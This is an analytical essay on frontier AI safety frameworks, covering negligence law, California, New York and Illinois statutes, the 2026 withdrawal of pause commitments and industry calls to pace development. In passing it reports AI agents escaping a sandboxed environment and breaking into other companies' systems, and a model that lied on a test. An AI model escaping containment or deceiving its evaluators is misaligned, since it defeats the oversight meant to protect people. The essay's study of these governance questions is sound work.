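Wildeford's point is that a common precaution exposes companies that skip it to negligence claims. The best-known American case on this point began in March 1928, when the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast and a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. In 1932 a federal appeals court found the tugs at fault, although only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair measure of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

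The ruling affects how many adopters a tipping point requires, because a court may fault a firm for omitting a precaution that nearly every other firm also omits. A single adopter can help the court reach that finding by showing that the precaution exists, works and is affordable. One firm could then be enough, if somebody has suffered harm and sues.

Hand later reduced the test to a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

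*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose an extra round of testing costs $2 million and would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. The test would avoid an expected loss of $5 million, so skipping it would be negligent even if no rival ran it. Nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably for frontier AI, so lawyers would probably spend much of a trial arguing about what other developers do.

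This argument is much stronger for testing than for publishing a framework. A person who sues for negligence must show that the omission caused the harm. Skipping a test might lead a company to release a dangerous model, but it is hard to see how failing to publish a policy would injure anyone. A published framework could still matter in court because it records which dangers the company foresaw and which precautions it considered feasible, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend vaguer wording.

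### How California, New York and Illinois wrote the practice into law

California's legislators first tried to go well beyond existing practice. SB 1047 would have required safety testing, audits and a way to shut models down, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch".

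The legislature found in the Act that the major developers had already established the publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Twelve companies had frameworks at that point, while eight of the twenty Seoul signatories did not. The legislators evidently cared more about which companies had adopted the practice than about how many had. The contrast with SB 1047 also suggests that lawmakers found it easier to require what the leading developers already did, although the two bills differed in many other ways.

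New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text and takes effect in January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. Developers sell the same models throughout the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

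Developers that already published frameworks did not all welcome a law requiring them. The Future of Life Institute recorded the following positions.

| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support, after raising concerns | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through an industry group | Opposed through an industry group |
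| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through an industry group |
| xAI | Supported by its chief executive, Elon Musk | No public stance | No public stance |

DNA suppliers that screened their orders wanted a law so that their competitors would bear the same cost. Anthropic's record fits that pattern, and OpenAI moved towards it. But OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found a political group that had raised more than $125 million and campaigned against "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Google and Meta seem to have preferred to keep control of their frameworks rather than make their rivals publish too.

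In the six-firm model, a large enough flat fine removes the tipping point, which helps explain why a modest law can be enough for publication. With the earlier illustrative costs, a fine just over 0.4 would secure publication (*c* = 1.4), but a pause (*c* = 4) would need a fine above 3.

SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish. New York's penalties for repeated violations go up to $3 million. Penalties of this size might be enough to get a company to publish a document, but they are trivial compared with the value of releasing a leading model a few weeks earlier.

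The laws also do not cover many of the companies that had not published a framework. California's duty applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts small developers and any company that reaches the frontier with less computing power. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend by January 2027 whether these definitions need to change.

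Congress could still override state laws. Zhang and colleagues noted that an executive order of December 2025 generally cannot override them on its own. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### A duty to publish and a duty about content

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe in it how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The Act does not set the thresholds, define adequate safeguards or specify when a company must hold back a model, so a developer with a weak approach can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

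The duty to follow the framework is the stronger of these, because it makes the company's own promises enforceable. A developer that promises to run three tests before every release and then runs two has broken the law. But if it first rewrites the framework to require two tests, and publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days, it has complied. In the model by Han and colleagues, a penalty for breaking pledges helped careful developers, but a developer had to give up a real advantage to earn a pledge's protection. In California, a vague framework meets the requirement and is also harder to break.

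A framework's contents can change quickly under such a law, as Anthropic's have. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and May 2025, and another four between February and May 2026. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in the first of the 2026 versions, a month after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the Act prevented it. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California and EU law, so the Act's penalties may not cover promises that appear only in its voluntary policy, although no court has ruled on this.

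The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires frameworks to cover the same ten topics and adds an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit makes it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it, but the auditor cannot reject a threshold for being too high.

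SB 53 leaves a company that has followed a weak framework open to a negligence claim. The act's duties add to those under other laws, and the legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care". A court could therefore find, as in the case of the tugs, that the whole industry had done too little.

European law specifies more of what a framework must contain. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. The Code of Practice asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that they have to plan for abilities before they appear. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide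 turnover.

What counts as a "state-of-the-art" framework also changes with what leading developers are willing to do. If one company develops a better test, regulators can ask why the others have not adopted it. But the AI Office will have fewer good examples to point to if several leading developers weaken their frameworks together.

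## The promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023, Anthropic wrote in its first safety framework that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer quoted the sentence when it reported that Anthropic had dropped the commitment in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also said when they would stop. The Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had weakened or voided their promises by June 2026.

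| Company | Original promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety procedures cannot keep up, except in an extreme emergency | February 2026: delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong protections |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release no model whose risk after safeguards is above "medium", and stop developing any model above "high" | April 2025: safeguards must be ready before release at the High threshold and during development at Critical, but OpenAI may adjust this if a rival is less careful |
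| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready in time | February 2025: its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025: release no "high" risk model, and stop developing any "critical" one | By June 2026: weakened or voided, in the institute's judgement |

The phrase "weakened or voided" covers very different changes. Anthropic removed its promise, whereas OpenAI kept a rule about stopping and added an exception. The evidence on Meta is the thinnest. The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreat from pausing, but does not mention pausing in its recommendations for Meta and OpenAI.

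### Clauses about rivals

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its own protections, though it said it would also press the American government to act.

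OpenAI added its own exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

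Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause commitment with three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
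| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. The first two also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also counted models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

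Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. It added a statement saying so in April after readers asked for clarification, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has followed this stated intention.

### What the 2026 index measured

The Future of Life Institute gave seven outside reviewers evidence on nine companies, organised under 37 indicators in six areas. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks: how a company identifies risks, measures them, handles them and decides who is responsible. In this area Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

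Anthropic had the best grade for its framework about three months after dropping its pause commitment, and its overall grade stayed at C+. The reviewers objected strongly to the change, but it had little effect on the company's ranking. One reason is that no indicator measures only pausing, so a company can offset a dropped promise with better risk reports.

Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. The grades are informed opinions about documents, and a one-step difference between two companies means little. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable where anyone can compare the old and new wording, as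 with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It wrote in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

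In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had become unworkable because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more powerful models by itself. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

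Other statements put more weight on competition. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

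Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, instead presents the change mainly as the repair of a badly designed policy (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He writes that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging pause, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

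He also disagreed with the official explanation, writing "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem". He thought the race was not a prisoners' dilemma, because some companies just behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise to pause once everyone else does will never take effect.

The institute's reviewers called the companies' retreat a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers. Numerical thresholds would address part of Karnofsky's complaint, because they leave staff less room to argue. But they are useful only if they measure the danger, and Anthropic says the science is not ready for that.

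### Would a lone pause reduce the total risk?

Suppose four developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 7.8 per cent. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, that falls to 5.9 per cent. To cancel out this reduction, the pause would have to raise each remaining developer's chance from 2 to about 2.7 per cent. That might happen if customers, researchers and investors moved to those developers and helped them go faster. Nobody has measured such an effect, but increasing every rival's risk by a third would be a large effect for one company's pause to have.

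This calculation fits accidents in which a company loses control of its own model. Misuse is closer to the DNA case, where a dangerous buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen. If the most careful developer pauses, it removes a model that someone seeking help with a weapon probably would not have chosen. Anthropic's premise is therefore convincing for misuse but much weaker for accidents.

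A pause might also reduce risk by persuading others to act. Williams and Freund argued that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Karnofsky expected that the company would instead look "deluded and over-alarmist" and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. His main evidence was Anthropic's experience assessing the risk from biological weapons. The company strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, but nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Governments are unlikely to respond to a pause based on evidence like that, though they might respond to one that followed a visible accident.

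### Losing ground to less careful firms

OpenAI provided a test six months after Anthropic's change. On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath linked the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

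Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pause is evidence against that prediction, since its framework required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical threshold. But the incident would have put pressure on OpenAI even without a framework. Karnofsky also had in mind a pause that might last years, until a company could protect its models from the best state hackers. A company may have good reason to fear a pause that long even if it can manage a short one.

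OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring also added about 20 per cent to its computing costs, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The safety lost when a careful company falls behind depends on who overtakes it. On the institute's scale, where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. If Anthropic lost the lead to OpenAI, influence would pass to a company that the reviewers thought only slightly less careful, while losing it to xAI would be much worse. Any developer that believes itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument for not pausing, but each is assessing itself, and at most one can be right.

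Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, so it accepts that the premise has limits. It also put its 2025 weapons safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". The argument therefore doesn't justify skipping every precaution that rivals skip. It applies when a precaution is so burdensome that the company could no longer compete.

### Whether a conditional promise is more honest

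Williams and Freund set out three options for a company that could not meet its own requirements. It could keep the promise and pause. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

If a company knows that it will not pause, saying so is more honest and stops outsiders from relying on a protection that doesn't exist. But many people had already relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, and even if the company was honest in 2026, it may still have misled people before then. A reader replying to Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

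A promise can also change what a company does, even if the company might eventually break it. Karnofsky credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because staff across the company knew it had publicly committed to this. He expected embarrassment over missed goals to provide enough pressure in future. That may work for goals that take staff time, but embarrassment is a small penalty compared with the revenue from releasing a leading model.

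Anthropic could have stayed honest without giving up so much. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have made other unconditional promises, such as to keep a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or to get board approval before releasing models above a certain level. These promises would be easy enough to keep whatever rivals did.

### Joining conditions and leaving conditions

The promises "I will if you will" and "I may stop if you stop" both depend on what rivals do, but they affect a group very differently.

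In the six-firm model with a cost of 4, a firm that pauses alone loses 3, while each firm gains 2 if all six pause. Suppose each firm promises to pause once the other five have made the same promise. No firm then risks pausing alone, so the promises can create a group that would never form if one firm had to go first. However, any single firm can block the agreement by refusing to join, and Karnofsky thought some would want to block it.

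A leaving condition applies to firms that are already keeping a promise, and it can deter the first lapse. If all six firms are pausing, one that resumes alone gets 5 instead of 2, but if its exit releases the others, it ends up with 0. The threat works only if everyone can tell whether a firm has lapsed. Otherwise, a firm can leave because it wrongly believes another has lapsed, its exit releases the next firm, and the agreement collapses even though no one cheated.

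Mistakes are likely when each firm judges all the others. Six firms watching five rivals each make 30 judgements. If all six are complying and each judgement has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one firm will think it has been released from its promise. If a single trusted assessor judges each firm once instead, that chance falls to 11 per cent. The danger is greater if firms want to be released, because their errors will then tend to favour release.

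OpenAI's exception is a leaving condition, as was Anthropic's of October 2024. OpenAI's announcement did not define "high-risk" or "comparable", and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's release meets those terms. Its promise to announce any adjustment is valuable because rivals would know what had happened and why. Its promise to remain more protective than the rival is a weaker limit, because if the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still keep the promise.

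Recent disputes suggest how hard such judgements would be. Gallagher, who writes about cases tracked by The Midas Project, described three:

- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said its framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.
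- The same month, Google updated its Deep Think system, whose score on a reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of the earlier model still applied, then that it had done additional ones.
- In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

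The Midas Project campaigns on these issues, and the companies dispute its readings. Such disagreements make it hard to tell whether xAI's release would have entitled OpenAI to lower its safeguards. The xAI case had a numerical limit and a published score, and people still disagreed about whether the rule applied.

The people who assess risk inside a company can also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

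Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's 2026 policy as a reversal of the starting point. The company used to begin with strong protections and might lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals do the same. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause, so a rival's lapse cannot release it from one. But the new condition for pausing requires "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, so doubt about any one of them can prevent it from being met. If Anthropic had four such rivals and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the condition would hold only 41 per cent of the time. Karnofsky expected these clauses to do little good or harm, and described them mainly as a signal of intentions.

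### Causes other than rivalry

The pause commitment became more expensive as models approached the thresholds. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion. If the chance of having to pause in the next year rises from 2 per cent to 50 per cent, the expected cost of the promise rises from $200 million to $5 billion, even if no competitor has done anything new.

The timing of Anthropic's withdrawal fits this explanation well. On 10 February 2026, the company said that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). It withdrew the pause commitment two weeks later. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years.

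Poor measurement made the problem worse. Under the old policy, a company that could not rule out a dangerous ability had to act as if the model had it. This rule is sensible when the precaution is a better filter, but much harder to accept when it is a pause of unknown length. Anthropic also found that more powerful models were already available by the time a long laboratory study finished. Better tests would have eased this part of the problem regardless of what competitors did.

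The law is a less convincing cause. A company that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to remove its boldest promises, and California's SB 53 took effect eight weeks before Anthropic's change. But by then the law probably no longer covered Anthropic's voluntary policy, because the company had a separate compliance document. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change since February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the bill. The law may still have affected how companies arrange their promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026).

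Rivalry and these other causes reinforce one another. A pause would hurt a developer largely because competitors would use the time. But rivalry alone would have given Anthropic nearly as much reason to abandon its promise in 2024, when it already had strong competitors. By 2026 it had a further reason, because it might soon have to keep the promise.

### Unravelling or parallel retreat

Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Each company's retreat could have made the next one easier.

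The clauses may also have a common source. When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested that a company might continue if others' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, quotes the passage. Three companies that followed this suggestion, or received similar legal advice, could have arrived at similar exceptions without copying one another.

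The timing of Anthropic's final step also suggests that it was not part of a chain. Karnofsky began pushing for it two months before OpenAI published its clause, and neither he nor the company named a rival's weakened promise as the reason. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's statement that the feared situation had not yet arisen. It was acting on what it expected rivals to do, and in the models such expectations can lead parties to abandon an agreement before anyone has broken it.

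The record so far fits parallel retreat better than copying. The companies faced the same approaching thresholds, unreliable tests and lack of regulation, and each made its promise easier to escape. Some copying is still plausible, particularly of wording, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Anthropic's withdrawal could still lead other companies to abandon their commitments. Williams and Freund worried that companies would use it as an excuse to weaken them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" OpenAI's pause in August is evidence against such an effect, although the company was rewriting its framework at the same time. Microsoft and G42 are a clearer test. Both still had conditions for halting development and release in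 METR's count of December 2025, before Anthropic withdrew. If they remove those conditions and cite Anthropic's decision, there will be much stronger evidence that one company's withdrawal leads others to follow.

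## The calls to slow development in 2026

On 4 June 2026, a little over three months after dropping its own pause commitment, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The call is compatible with dropping the earlier commitment, because a company that would lose too much by pausing alone may still gain if all its rivals pause too.

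Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into other companies' systems.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, about 1,200 employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

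The signers included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing. He also reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who took each company's staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
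| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within about a day, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what employees would do if their employer refused to slow down.

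Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording played down the danger. He complained that the phrase about addressing "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of test environments or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, since it let people who disagreed about the danger all sign. But it also means that readers can infer from a signature only the weakest belief that the signers share.

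### What each signer learned about the others

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose the chief scientists of two companies both favour a joint slowdown, but each will say so publicly only if sure that the other will too. A journalist privately tells each what the other thinks. The first now knows that the second agrees, but doesn't know whether the second has been told the first's view. The first may therefore expect the second to keep quiet, and keep quiet too. Publishing both names on one list removes that doubt.

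The list also helps when the group is larger. Suppose six chief scientists will each speak up only if at least four of the other five agree. If each gives every rival a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least four do is only 34 per cent. If the list raises each of those estimates to 95 per cent, the chance rises to 98 per cent, and all six become much more willing to speak without having changed their own views.

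In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, a poll of players' preferences worked in much the same way, but those players gained from switching once enough others had switched. If a company that kept going after the others stopped could take the market, it would still be tempted to overtake its rivals, even knowing that they would like to slow down.

The statement also showed its signers what others believed, but not what others were doing. In Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment, information about what people did outweighed information about their opinions when the two conflicted. Schulman seems to have seen this limitation, because he added that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

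### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the timing of the responses.

| Eastern time | Who | What he said | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Development needs pacing | Signed the July statement |
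| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Had stayed out of the industry-wide calls earlier in 2026 |
| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Said in July that pacing might be necessary |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is right but the details need work | Had supported having the ability to slow down |

Axios had already written in July that momentum for a slowdown had reached "a historic tipping point", and four rival companies agreeing within nine hours looks even more like one. The evidence of influence is also better here than in most of the earlier cases, because all three men who followed Amodei named him or his essay. There is little doubt that the essay prompted them to post that day.

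It is much less clear that the essay changed the views of Altman, Hassabis or Musk. Altman had told reporters in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. In an interview recorded the day before the essay appeared, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A Google researcher who signed the July statement listed Hassabis among the leaders who had already backed the ability to slow down. Musk had not joined the industry's calls that summer, but he had signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.

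All four also had the same reasons to speak. Amodei said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the incident at OpenAI had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. Both reasons applied to every developer. The midterm elections were 51 days away. Members of Congress were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen.

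Most likely, common causes brought the four men close to the same position, and the essay determined when they announced it. A chief executive gives up very little by agreeing with a rival on social media, and the first endorsement made the next one even safer. So there may have been a tipping point in what the head of an AI company could say in public. A tipping point in conduct would require each company that slowed to make slowing more attractive to the others, and as of 12 September no company had slowed.

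### One step alone and two with others

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

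Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it took without waiting for anyone. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development. Amodei defined pacing loosely, as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that a company had done so. He wrote that it did not mean halting training or technical progress. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the general direction without specifying a date, a rate or a model they would hold back.

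They did not make a conditional commitment either. Any of them could have promised to slow development by a stated amount once three named rivals had promised the same, and would not have had to slow down unless those rivals agreed.

Amodei expects that a safety practice one company adopts alone will spread through recruitment. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He wrote that other companies then almost always "become much more interested" in that practice. If he is right, companies that don't adopt the practice lose recruits, whereas most voluntary commitments carry no penalty for omission. He named no example, though, and has an interest in being believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but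 worried that applicants might cite a practice to show that they would fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. Recruitment also seems more likely to spread outside evaluation than slower development, since many researchers want to work on the strongest models.

### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they waited for the government, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that protect them from competitors.

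His test can't distinguish a cynical company from a sincere one. In the six-firm model, even a firm that sincerely wants a joint pause would refuse to go first if it would lose too much by pausing alone. It is fair to ask the companies why they left out the smaller steps between agreeing with an essay and stopping work, such as a conditional promise with named partners.

### The objection about China

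Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would catch up. Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having similar doubts. Amodei accepted part of the argument. He thought that American companies' lead over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow on their own, and that slowing further would create a serious security risk.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese companies. If they stop completely while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead is gone in six months. If they work at half speed, the lead lasts a year, but they make six months of progress in that time. Either way, they gain six months for safety work. Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two", which on these assumptions would require a larger lead or an agreement with China.

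The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American models, because slowing American developers would then slow Chinese ones too. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would preserve the American lead for longer. In November he welcomed an incident-reporting hotline that the White House had set up with China, although reporting accidents is a much smaller step than limiting development.

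Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Two governments would be easier to bring to an agreement than nine companies, but each government would have to verify the conduct of companies it cannot inspect.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short agreement officially titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) used that name, and Amodei linked to a copy filed under it in an archive of presidential documents. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) instead called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier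 Responsibilities", which may be a heading inside the document. Trump had told federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that each company would have four layers of control:

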